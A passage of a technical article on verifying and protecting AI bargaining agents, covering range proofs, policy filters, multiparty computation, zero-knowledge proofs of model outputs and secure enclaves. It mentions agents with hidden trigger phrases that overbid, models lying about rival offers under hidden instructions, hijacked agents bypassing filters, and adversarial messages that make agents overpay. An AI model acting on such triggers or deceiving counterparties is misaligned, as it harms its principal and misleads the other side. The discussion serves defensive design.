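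The seller can't read the 80 from this number but can calculate with it. When the buyer's agent offers 65, the seller divides the commitment by g⁶⁵ and gets g¹⁵ × hʳ, a commitment to the difference of 15. The agent then proves that the difference is between 0 and 127 by committing to seven bits and showing that they are the difference written in binary. If the agent offered 95, the difference would be −15, which in arithmetic with remainders becomes a number far too large to write in seven bits.

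The agents in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* use Groth16 for their range proofs. Groth16 proofs are very short and quick to check, but the system needs a setup in which somebody generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs.

Each proof must also refer to a limit the agent committed to earlier. Otherwise it shows only that the offer falls within some range, which is true of every offer. The paper has the agents commit to encrypted limits before the talks, but it does not state that the later proofs refer to those limits.

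Generating a proof reportedly takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end device, which is encouraging, but the paper's timings for individual steps add up to more than its totals. A negotiation of medium complexity took 6.1 rounds on average, so even one proof per round would take 488 milliseconds. The agents also spend 120 milliseconds checking that a deal is possible and 45 on attestation, which brings the total to 653. Yet the paper reports 580 milliseconds for a whole insurance negotiation of medium complexity and 520 for a purchasing one. Some steps may have run in parallel, though the paper doesn't mention this.

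The paper's privacy figures are harder to interpret. It reports that an insurance negotiation exposes 12 to 16 bits of information, but doesn't explain how they were counted. The premiums in its data run from $1,121 to $63,770, and 16 bits can identify any whole-dollar amount in that range. All the tests were simulations based on two public datasets. They make it plausible that range proofs are fast enough for live bargaining, but are weak evidence of how much the whole system leaks.

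### Who certifies the limit?

The main objection to range proofs is that the prover chooses the range. In the device-native system, users set their own limits, and the paper doesn't describe anyone certifying them. If the buyer authorized only 80 but the agent commits to 100, the agent can still produce a valid proof for an offer of 95.

The objection matters little where the committed number is itself the rule. A seller who wants the buyer's acceptance threshold to stay fixed doesn't care whether the buyer chose 76 or 71. The floor of 6 in the worked example doesn't have to match any outside fact, because the seller has bound itself to accept 6 and refuse anything less.

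Authority, by contrast, comes from the principal, so the natural remedy is for the principal to sign the limit. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for agents that spend money. The human owner signs it, and it contains a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the agent's policy and the largest amount the agent may spend on its own.

The certificate shows that amount openly, so it would reveal the buyer's 80. The fingerprint could reveal it too, because a seller who can guess the rest of the policy could compute the fingerprint for each of the 101 possible limits and see which one matches. The buyer should therefore sign a commitment to 80, which includes a random number that prevents the seller from finding the limit this way. The seller can then check that an offer of 65 is within a limit the buyer personally signed, and the buyer would find it hard to disown the deal. An operator who committed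 to 100 instead would not have the buyer's signature on that commitment.

Other parties can certify other facts. For example, a bank could sign a commitment to the buyer's account balance, and the agent could then prove that the balance covers its offer. This would show that the buyer can pay, but not that the buyer has agreed to pay.

Nobody can certify that a number is the principal's true reservation value. Suppose the seller's agent proves that its committed floor is at least 74. The seller may have chosen 74 only to look tough and would actually accept 60. If the talks fail, it can make a new commitment. A buyer should treat such a proof as ordinary bluster unless the seller would lose something by abandoning the commitment.

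### Proving a small filter instead of the whole model

A language model performs billions of calculations to write one message, and proving all of them is much harder than proving that 65 is less than 80. But the agent's developer can put a small, fixed program between the model and the counterparty. The program checks each offer the model proposes and sends only those that pass. The agent then only has to prove that the program ran correctly.

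Wang describes a filter like this for payments, though without zero-knowledge proofs. It makes eight checks, including the size of the payment, the recipient, the time of day, the remaining balance and the budget. If no policy permits a payment, the request goes to the human owner. The filter works only if the agent has no other way to reach the key that signs payments, because a hijacked agent that can call the signing function directly can bypass the checks.

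If each offer comes with a proof that it passed the filter, the counterparty doesn't have to rely on that arrangement. It can refuse any offer without a valid proof, so an agent gains nothing by bypassing the filter.

The filter can fully enforce the limit on the agent's authority. If the limit is 80, the filter blocks an offer of 95 no matter what phrase triggered the offer, so nobody has to search the model for triggers. A trigger could still make the agent offer 80 immediately, but that would hurt the buyer, not the seller.

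Budgets need more care because an agent can have several offers open at once. Suppose an agent with 80 to spend offers 65 to each of two sellers at the same time. Each offer is within the limit, but the buyer can't pay for both. Wang's filter handles this by setting the money aside in the same step as the budget check. A proved filter would also have to commit to a running total and update it with each offer. Even then, the buyer could show each seller a different total unless the sellers have access to a shared record.

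The commitment has to cover all the agent's policies, because the filter in Wang's design approves a payment if any one of them permits it. A certificate based on a strict policy would mislead the seller if a looser one were also in force.

The filter can also enforce a fixed acceptance rule by comparing the seller's price with the committed threshold, so the model doesn't decide whether to accept. The model can still write the messages that accompany the decision.

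A filter on the model's suggested price is less useful for keeping a buyer's personal data out of the price. If the seller's model suggests 74 after being given the buyer's postcode, a filter that receives only the 74 can't detect whether the postcode affected it. The developer could instead let a formula set the price from the cost, the quantity and the round, and prove that these were its only inputs. Or the filter could keep the model's price within 2 points of a standard price, so that the postcode could change the price by at most 4 points.

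A filter can enforce truthfulness only if the agent uses prepared sentences. The filter could allow "Another buyer has offered 78" only if the agent holds an offer of 78 with a valid signature, and the proof could hide the signer's name. The offer could still be a sham signed by the seller's relative. In free text, the model can suggest a rival offer in too many ways for a simple program to catch them all. More generally, Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply where someone has to judge whether a rule follows the spirit of the law. Free text can also reveal the principal's limit, and a valid proof about the price doesn't prevent that.

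### Hiding both sides' numbers

In the worked example, the buyer had to reveal its value so that the seller could prove something about it. Secure multiparty computation removes that need by letting several parties compute a result from their private numbers without showing them to one another. Andrew Yao introduced the classic case in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

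A buyer and a seller have almost the same problem when they want to know whether a deal is possible at all. The device-native agents run such a check before they start to bargain, using Paillier encryption, which allows people to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A simple version of the check, for prices from 0 to 100, could work like this:

1. The buyer encrypts a list of 101 entries, one for each possible floor, and keeps the key. Since its limit is 80, entries 0 to 80 contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0.
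2. The seller, whose floor is 60, picks entry 60. It adds an encrypted 0, which changes the entry's appearance but not its content, and sends it back.
3. The buyer decrypts the entry, finds a 1 and tells the seller that a deal is possible.

The buyer doesn't know which entry the seller picked, and the seller doesn't know where the ones stop. For larger numbers, practical protocols compare bits instead of sending long lists.

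This version protects only against parties who follow the rules but try to learn the other side's limit from what they receive. A dishonest buyer could fill the list with the numbers 0 to 100 and read the seller's floor from the reply. To prevent that, the buyer would have to prove in zero knowledge that the list has the right form. Even a perfect check leaks information about the other side's limit if one side can repeat it with different limits of its own.

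The device-native system's success rate fell by 8% when the developers removed the check, because the agents then wasted time on hopeless negotiations. Damle and colleagues propose a faster comparison, but it needs outside notaries, such as law firms or accountants. The notaries learn neither of the numbers being compared as long as everyone follows the protocol and no three of the five participants collude.

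The best-known real use of multiparty computation is a January 2008 auction in which Danish farmers traded sugar beet production rights. *Secure multiparty computation goes live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, calls it the first large-scale practical application of the method. Each farmer stated how much they wanted to buy or sell at each possible price, and the auction computed the price at which supply matched demand.

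These bids could have shown Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor, how much the rights were worth to each farmer. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, 80% of the bidders who answered a survey said confidentiality was important to them. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been very expensive, as Bogetoft and colleagues explain, so Danisco, the growers' association and a research project jointly acted as the auctioneer instead.

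The idea builds on splitting a secret number into random parts. Suppose two farmers want to buy 20 and 35 tons at a certain price. Counting wraps around to 0 after 100, so 101 counts as 0. The farmer who wants 20 tons gives the three institutions 50, 40 and 31. The farmer who wants 35 gives them 12, 90 and 34. Each institution adds the parts it holds, which gives 62, 29 and 65. These add up to 55, the total demand, although no institution has seen either farmer's figure.

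To find the price, the institutions compare total demand with total supply at a price in the middle of the range, then repeat this in the upper or lower half. Comparing hidden totals takes extra rounds of messages, but 101 possible prices need only seven comparisons. Each result can be revealed safely because anyone could work it out from the final price.

The Danish auction used a more elaborate protocol that was secure as long as at least two of the three institutions were honest. The auction involved roughly 1,200 farmers and took about half an hour, according to *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014). Three PCs processed some 2,400 bids without decrypting any of them, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). The protocol revealed only the price and the list of buyers and sellers.

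The auction used the method successfully with real money almost two decades ago, but a negotiation between two parties is harder in some ways. With 1,200 farmers, the final price reveals little about any one of them. If a buyer and a seller jointly compute the midpoint of 80 and 60, each can work out the other's number from their own and the result, 70, as in a settlement escrow. Two parties who distrust each other also can't rely on an honest majority, and whoever learns the result first can walk away before the other sees it.

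Canetti and colleagues raise the related concern that hiding participants' reports without a mediator gives participants more moves during the protocol, and so new opportunities for threats. Their own protocol avoids this problem because the buyer only reports a value. An earlier version of their work combined the two methods to hide both the rule and the reports, but this brought back the opportunities for threats.

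## The case for proving that a committed language model made the offers

A filter between the model and the counterparty can prove that every offer stays within 80, but not that a price is independent of the buyer's postcode. It also can't prove that the model wrote the rest of the message. Someone at the seller's firm could type "Several people are coming to see it tomorrow" next to an acceptable price, and the filter would let it through.

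To close these gaps, the counterparty needs evidence about the model itself. Suppose the seller commits to a model before the talks and later proves that this model produced "74" in response to a certain prompt. If the prompt contains no postcode, the postcode can't have affected the price, unless something else in the prompt hints at where the buyer lives. A proof for each message would also complete an auditor's work by showing that the model in the real negotiation is the one the auditor tested.

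### What the proof has to state

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives a precise version of the statement. Sable is a program that proves what a language model wrote, and its statement has five parts:

- a commitment to the model's weights
- the rules for generating text: how random the choice of words is, how long a reply may get, and which symbols end it
- the full prompt
- the reply, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words)
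- a random number that the verifier chose

The random number, the commitment, the rules and the prompt together determine the seed for the model's random choices. The proof shows that the model's weights, the prompt and the seed produce exactly this reply.

If the buyer's agent could choose the seed, it could generate a hundred replies and send the one its owner likes best. If the proof ignored the rules for ending a reply, the agent could cut "I can pay 70 if you deliver by Friday" down to "I can pay 70", because the beginning of a genuine reply would also count as genuine. For a model with published weights, anyone can recompute the commitment from the files, so the seller can check which model it is without trusting the buyer.

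### How to prove what a model calculated

A language model turns a prompt into text by multiplying lists of numbers by its weights, adding up the products, applying a few curved functions to the results, and repeating this in dozens of layers. Ordinary hardware uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs, the processors that run most language models, may add in a different order when they handle more requests at once. The tiny difference that results can change one token, which can change all the later ones.

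A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so Solberg replaces the model with an integer version. Each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, rounding always follows a fixed rule, and lookup tables replace the nonlinear functions.

The prover then commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment in every proof. For each proof, it also commits to the intermediate results, which are about 83 billion numbers when the prompt and reply total 4,096 tokens.

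Most of the calculation is sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. For example, the prover might claim that multiplying the matching entries of the lists (3, 1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 1, 3) and adding the results gives 27 (6 + 4 + 2 + 15).

1. The prover cuts each list in half and draws a straight line from the first half to the second. For the first list this gives (3 − t, 1 + 4t), which is (3, 1) at t = 0 and (2, 5) at t = 1. For the second list it gives (2 − t, 4 − t). Multiplying and adding gives p(t) = 10 + 10t − 3t², and the prover sends this formula.
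2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 10 + 17 = 27. It then picks a random value for t, say 2.
3. At t = 2 the lists shrink to (1, 9) and (0, 2). The prover now has to show that their products add up to p(2) = 18.
4. It repeats the procedure and sends q(s) = 2s + 16s². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 18 and picks s = 3. The lists shrink to the single numbers 25 and 6, and the verifier checks that 25 × 6 = q(3) = 150.
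5. The last two numbers are weighted sums of the original lists. For example, 25 = 2×3 − 3×1 − 4×2 + 6×5. The prover shows that 25 and 6 match the lists it committed to.

A prover who claimed 28 would have to send a false formula in place of p(t). Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t, and Sable draws each t at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the false formula would almost certainly fail later. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of 8,192 products takes only 13 rounds.

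The curved functions need a different check, because the prover has to show that it took every value from the right table. Suppose the table contains 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the calculation used 4, 9 and 9. The prover commits to how often it used each entry (0, 1, 2 and 0 times). The verifier then picks a random number, say 19, and checks that the two sides agree:

1/(19 − 4) + 1/(19 − 9) + 1/(19 − 9) = 1/(19 − 4) + 2/(19 − 9)

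If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(19 − 5), and the counts it had already committed to would almost certainly give a different total. In Sable, each table entry combines an input with its correct output.

Sable works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, which creates a loophole. If the prover used the same false entry exactly that many times, the false terms would add up to zero. This is possible because a proof for 4,096 tokens looks up about 108 billion values. Sable prevents it by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

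### What provers can do in late 2026

zkLLM, a prover from 2024, needed 803 seconds on a data-center GPU to prove 2,048 tokens of a model with 13 billion weights. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion, in 92.5 seconds. Solberg measured this on one newer GPU and puts the cost at 6.4 cents, based on a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from the newer GPU, and zkLLM also does something that Sable doesn't: it hides the weights.

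Sable's proof takes about 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It isn't zero-knowledge, so it reveals some of the intermediate results to the verifier, who also has to see the whole prompt. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for auditors and for models whose weights are already public.

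For an auditor with the open weights, the full prompt and a suitable GPU, it is easier to run the integer model again and compare the text than to use a proof. Solberg's own software ran a 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds. A proof mainly helps a verifier who has no such GPU.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg, whose own prover competes with it, reports that it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, a common data-center GPU, it handles about 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different checking method and not the Llama model, reports that a single window takes 58.8 seconds to prove and about 21 seconds to verify.

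Most of the 111 tokens a second are input, not output. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the one that follows the window, and confirms that it was the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the agent has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

Despite its name, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is the work of an independent researcher. Song objects that FlashProve and similar provers work on an integer or fixed-point substitute for the floating-point model that companies run. Song's system leaves the floating-point model unchanged, records its intermediate results and proves that a random sample of them is correct to within rounding error. It is also meant to hide the prompt. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) likewise replace full proofs with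 sampling to save time.

Checking a sample of the calculation works well against a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because that changes nearly every step, but it works badly for bargaining, where changing one token can turn an offer of 65 into 95. By default, Song's system may accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule, and Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and the tolerance would have to be below 0.7% to catch one altered token in a message of 150.

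Song's measurements also come from much smaller models. A complete proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights. A test on a model with 30 billion covered only one part of the scheme and used public weights. The argument that the newest version of the prover hides everything it should is still incomplete.

Most other zero-knowledge provers have only handled small models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) and *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) worked with GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) tested parts of even smaller models and projected how long GPT-2 would take. The other figures in this table come from a survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

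| Prover | Model | Reported speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one pass | Measured |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | about 0.3 seconds per token | Measured |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute | Measured |
| *NanoZK* | GPT-2 | about 14 minutes for one pass | Projected |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | Company's claim |

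The result in the last row would matter most for negotiations if it is accurate. Attestable, a start-up, reports zero-knowledge proofs for a model as large as Sable's, at a similar speed. But the result comes from a company blog post without peer review, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

### When the prompt contains the limit

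A buyer's agent usually has the buyer's limit of 80 in its prompt, so the buyer can't give the seller a Sable proof without revealing the limit. The buyer could move the limit from the prompt to the filter. The model would then bargain without access to the limit, and the filter would block any offer above 80.

This hides the reservation value but reveals the buyer's strategy. A seller who has the open weights and the prompt can run the buyer's agent privately, test a thousand messages, and send the one that gets the highest offer. The seller also supplies the random number for the seed, so it can try different numbers until the agent makes a generous reply. The buyer could prevent this by mixing in a secret number that it committed to before the talks, but the seller could still work out which replies are likely.

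The buyer could instead show the prompt and the proof only to an auditor, who would then know the limit, as in any escrow arrangement. Without an auditor, the buyer needs a proof that hides both the prompt and the weights. Solberg plans a zero-knowledge version of Sable but hasn't built it. For a bargaining agent, the inability to hide the prompt is a bigger obstacle than speed.

### What a negotiation of 20 messages would cost

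Nobody appears to have proved a whole negotiation between language models, so these figures are calculated from Solberg's measurements. Suppose each agent starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions and the two agents exchange 20 messages of 150 tokens, with each sending ten. By the end, each agent has processed about 4,000 tokens, which just fits into a 4,096-token proof.

| What the agents prove | GPU time | Cost |
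|---|---|---|
| One side, a proof for each of its 10 messages | up to 15 minutes | up to $0.64 |
| Both sides, a proof for each of the 20 messages | up to 31 minutes | up to $1.28 |
| One side, a single proof after the deal | about 1.5 minutes | about $0.06 |

The first two rows are upper limits, because the early messages involve much less text than the last ones. The third row assumes a small extension of Sable, which currently proves one reply to one prompt, to cover replies spread throughout a conversation. This should add little computation, because Solberg found that the computation needed depends on the total length of the text and hardly on how much of it the model wrote.

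The 186 deals that Claude models struck in Anthropic's one-week experiment averaged about $21. Proving every message on both sides would cost about 6% of that, and one proof per side after the deal would cost about 0.6%. The cost would hardly matter in the sale of a car or a house.

The delay is harder to accept, because every reply would take a minute and a half longer if it had to wait for its proof. The agents could instead negotiate at full speed and agree that the deal becomes binding only when the proofs arrive. The ten proofs from one side would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, and the other side would need about three minutes to check them on one processor core.

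FlashProve is less suited to the same negotiation, because a window of 1,024 tokens holds only a quarter of the conversation. Even if the window were large enough, FlashProve's default setting would need a separate proof for each of the 1,500 tokens that one side writes. At 9.3 seconds each in full batches, the proofs would take almost four hours on an H100. Proving only the token that states the price in each message would take about ten minutes. But such a proof treats the words before the price as given, so someone could write "My final offer, and I am in a great hurry, is" by hand and use the model only to generate the number.

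### What the integer version loses

On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. In a 150-token message, the two would pick different tokens at about 20 points, and after the first of these their messages would diverge. The integer version is also slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, is 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with a 0.7% increase for a common way of compressing models to eight bits.

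The loss is smaller on tests with right answers. Scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But Solberg also found a change in behavior that can go undetected in such scores. The integer version of a second model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of 1,319 math answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

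Nobody has measured how converting a model to integer arithmetic affects its bargaining. A model that writes out its reasoning more often might be more likely to mention its reservation value. The principal should therefore have an auditor test the integer version as a separate agent.

Song's objection about substitutes is weaker for a bargaining agent than for a large AI company. A company that serves millions of users has good reasons to keep its floating-point model, but the owner of a bargaining agent can run the integer version in the negotiation, so that the proof covers the model that made the offers. Solberg's software generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single user, slightly more than a standard eight-bit version on the same GPU. With 32 users at once, it reached 79% of the standard version's speed.

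The integer version also has no defined result if an intermediate value gets too large, and then there is nothing to prove. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text, or in 160 long sequences of random or repetitive text meant to produce one. But someone who knows the weights could search for text that causes this. A seller who found such text could send it as a message and then complain that the buyer's agent failed to deliver its proof.

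### Knowing which model spoke

This kind of proof shows which model wrote a message, but that model may still break the rules. For example, an agent that offers 95 whenever it reads "final offer" could attach a valid proof to that offer. The model could also write "I have another offer at 62" when it has none, and the proof would confirm only that the model wrote it. The rest of the prompt also matters, because a model that behaves well by default may follow a hidden instruction to lie.

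The counterparty therefore needs some other reason to trust the model it has identified. For a well-known open-weight model, years of public use provide some evidence, and the counterparty can run its own tests. For a private model, an auditor could test it and sign the commitment to its weights. Each proof would then link a message to a model that passed the audit.

Proving in zero knowledge that a hidden model obeys a rule would be better still. Fairness certificates are meant to do something similar, by showing that a model's decision wouldn't change if only a protected characteristic, such as a person's sex, were different. A buyer would want the same assurance that changing only its postcode wouldn't change the offers it receives.

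A seller could prove this for one decision at a time. It would turn off random sampling, run the committed model once with the buyer's real data and once with a postcode the buyer picked, and prove both prices. With Sable this would cost about 13 cents. The buyer would learn only about those two postcodes, and the seller would again have to reveal its prompt.

A proof for all inputs is much harder, because nobody can run the model on every message it might receive. The prover would have to derive it mathematically from the weights, and nobody appears to have published such a proof for a language model large enough to bargain.

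The closest work on large models is zkLLMPoT, which Xia and colleagues describe in their survey. The owner commits to a model, an auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the owner proves how well the model does on them without handing over the weights. It has worked for models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights. For the largest, the main calculations for one 512-token input took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

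Proving that a committed language model made the offers would let an auditor test a bargaining agent without holding a copy of it. At 131 seconds each, 3,000 test inputs would take about 109 hours on one GPU, which is reasonable for an audit that covers thousands of later deals. Because the owner commits to the model before seeing the tests, it can't adjust the model to pass them. But the tests would still only sample the model's behavior, so they could miss a rare trigger phrase.

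## The case for secure enclaves running attested code

Sable's proofs take much longer than running the model, and they can't yet hide the prompt. A secure enclave avoids both problems because it runs an ordinary model on secret inputs at close to normal speed. A signature from the processor replaces the mathematical proof.

An enclave can also let the agents tell each other their limits. With an auditor or a proof, each agent still has to hide its limit from the other. If both agents run in the same enclave and only the result comes out, the buyer's agent can tell the seller's agent that it can go up to 80.

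Several products offer this kind of protection. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia sells GPUs with a similar mode, so a large language model can run in the protected area too.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose the buyer, with its limit of 80, and the seller, with its limit of 60, rent a suitable machine from a cloud company. A session could go like this:

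1. Both sides agree on a program and read its source code. It contains the two agents, a cap that blocks any offer above the buyer's limit, and a rule about what may leave the enclave. Each side builds the program from the source and computes a digital fingerprint of the result.

2. The cloud company loads the program into an enclave, and the processor computes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded. The program then generates a new pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.

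3. The processor signs an attestation report. It contains the fingerprint, the version of the processor's internal software (its firmware), the public key, and a random number from each side to show that the report is new.

4. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, which is possible because the manufacturer certifies the signing keys. It also compares the fingerprint with its own and rejects outdated firmware.

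5. Only now does the buyer encrypt its 80 with the public key and send it. The seller does the same with its 60. The cloud company passes on both messages but can't read them.

6. The agents bargain in ordinary language. They can exchange their limits, discuss delivery dates and show each other documents.

7. If both agents accept, the program releases the price and the terms. If either one refuses or time runs out, it releases only "no deal". It then deletes the conversation, the limits and the private key.

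If a check fails in step 4, the buyer walks away without having revealed anything. Deleting the private key prevents a second attempt with the same secrets. If the seller had the cloud company restart the program, the program would generate a new key, and the buyer would have to send its limit again.

Because the program can read everything, it can also enforce rules that are hard to prove from outside. Suppose the seller's agent drafts the sentence "Another buyer has offered 78." The program could require the rival's message as evidence, have a second language model in the enclave read it, and block the sentence if the message doesn't exist. The second model could make the same sort of judgment as a human auditor, with the same risk of error, but no human auditor would learn the rival's name. The program could also be built with no way to receive the buyer's postcode, so that the postcode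 can't affect the price.

### Speed and cost

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues that put the slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs at no more than 7%. Nvidia has since released newer GPUs, so the figure is only a rough guide to current hardware.

In the earlier 20-message negotiation, the two agents write 3,000 tokens, which takes about 109 seconds at the 27.5 tokens a second that Solberg measured for a single user. A 7% slowdown would add less than 8 seconds and, at $2.50 an hour for the GPU, about half a cent. Proving all 20 messages with Sable would cost up to $1.28.

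Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that a standard check of a TDX attestation report takes only about 14 milliseconds, not counting the time to create and send the report. The agents also don't need an integer version of the model, so the principal doesn't have to worry about how converting the model would affect its bargaining.

### What the attestation report leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A program that overbids when it reads "final offer" would still get a valid attestation report, and reading the source code wouldn't expose the trigger if it were in the model's weights.

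The fingerprint also covers only what the processor loads at the start. If the buyer wants to keep its agent's prompt secret, it has to send the prompt later, along with the 80. The seller then knows the cap is in place, but not whether the buyer told its agent to lie. One remedy is to run an auditing program in an enclave as well. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes such a service, which examines a developer's proprietary material and issues a certificate without disclosing the material.

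A standard report also doesn't show who has physical control of the machine. The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses enclaves, treats this as a separate guarantee. Processor makers isolate and identify the program, but somebody else has to vouch for the building that houses the machine.

Finally, both sides have to trust the manufacturer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid reports for a fake enclave. A government negotiating an arms contract can't ignore this risk, though someone selling a car probably can.

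### Revealing a secret before getting paid

Stephenson and colleagues built their model for inventors, whose secret is the thing they want to sell. An inventor has to explain an idea to show its value, but an investor who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Suppose an idea is worth $100,000 with an investor's help but only $20,000 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and makes $20,000, and the investor gets nothing.

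In an enclave, the inventor's agent can explain the whole idea to the investor's agent. If they don't agree, the program deletes the explanation. The deal creates $80,000 more than the inventor could make alone, and the model splits this evenly. The inventor gets $60,000 and the investor keeps $40,000, so both prefer the enclave. The inventor gains nothing by withholding part of the idea, because the investor's agent pays only for what it sees. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the enclave is secure enough and the agents faithfully serve their principals.

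The result applies only partly to reservation values. The investor's agent can examine an invention and judge its worth, but the seller's agent can't check the buyer's true limit. The enclave makes it safe for the buyer to reveal that limit but doesn't give the buyer a reason to do so. As in a settlement escrow, a buyer with a limit of 80 could load 70 in the hope of a lower price.

Supporting documents can reduce the problem. A company's agent could show the board's minutes approving up to 80, and a seller's agent could show a binding offer from another buyer. Neither side would normally hand such papers to the other, but their agents can examine them in an enclave. The agents can also ask follow-up questions, which is an advantage over proofs of selected facts.

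### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also ask how much error the arrangement can tolerate. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to $100,000, and the investor's agent should offer 60% of the value but its offers are off by a random amount. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses the deal, and if it offers too much, the investor overpays.

Without a budget cap, the investor still gains on average as long as the errors stay below $40,000 in either direction. With a cap of $60,000, which is the correct price for the most valuable invention, the investor gains as long as the errors stay below $60,000. These limits are 0.4 and 0.6 on the model's scale, where the best invention is worth 1.

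The arrangement is less robust than these figures suggest. The model's formulas imply that even the smallest errors cut the investor's average gain in half, from $20,000 to $10,000, because half of all offers then fall short, if only by a cent, and the model doesn't allow a second offer. Real agents could correct such a mistake in their next message.

The assumption that errors are random is a bigger problem. A seller who finds words that make the buyer's agent overpay can use them every time, so the errors no longer balance out. The cap at least keeps the buyer from paying more than 80.

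### Forgetting on purpose

People can't deliberately forget a number or prove that they have forgotten it. An enclave can come close to doing both, because everyone can check in advance that its program deletes the conversation. Schlegel and Sun use game theory to work out what such credible forgetting would change.

The most direct benefit is that the two sides can share information for one negotiation only. A seller who learns that the buyer would have paid 80 could ask for 79 next time. If only the seller's agent learns the number, and the enclave then deletes it, the seller learns only the price. The seller can still work out the buyer's limit if the program sets the price halfway between the two sides' limits.

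Forgetting can also help the party that forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a customer visits the same shop on two days and can buy one item each day. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

A shop that remembers its customers charges 30 on the first day. If a customer buys, the shop infers that they value the item highly and charges them 60 on the second day. Otherwise it charges 30 again. Customers expect this, so those who would pay between 30 and 60 wait for the second day. The shop earns 45 on average.

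A shop that credibly forgets its customers charges 50 on both days. Nobody has a reason to hide their interest, half of the customers buy twice, and the shop earns 50 on average. In this example, the customers' average gain falls from 32.5 to 25. Those who would pay more than 60 bear about half of that loss, since they now pay 100 for the two items instead of 90. Those who would pay between 30 and 50 no longer buy anything.

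Schlegel and Sun's bazaar example is closer to haggling. A carpet seller asks for $10,000 and would accept $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000 and would pay up to $12,000. Each thinks the other might be too stubborn ever to give in, so both wait, although waiting wastes their time. Now suppose the buyer can forget how long the talks have lasted, and the seller can see this happen. The seller can no longer wear the buyer down by waiting, and in the equilibrium Schlegel and Sun describe, the seller accepts $4,000.

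A buyer could get this effect by running its agent in an enclave that erases the record of earlier rounds. But the example assumes that only the buyer can do this. A seller with the same technology could use it to insist on $10,000, and the talks might fail. Erasing the record can therefore give a party bargaining power as well as protect its secrets.

All these benefits depend on there being no other copy. If someone reads the enclave's memory during the session, deleting it later achieves nothing.

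### How valuable a secret enclaves can protect

Since someone may break into an enclave, Stephenson and colleagues ask how valuable a secret can be before trying to steal it becomes worthwhile. In their model, the parties split the secret among enclaves from different providers, and at least k providers must collude to read it. Let p be the chance that a breach of one enclave is detected, C the penalty each provider pays if the collusion is discovered, and ω the value of the secret.

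If the detections are independent, the chance that nobody notices anything is (1 − p)ᵏ. In that case, the colluders share the secret's value and each gains ω/k. Otherwise, each of them pays C. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C.

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the most valuable secret that the enclaves can protect:

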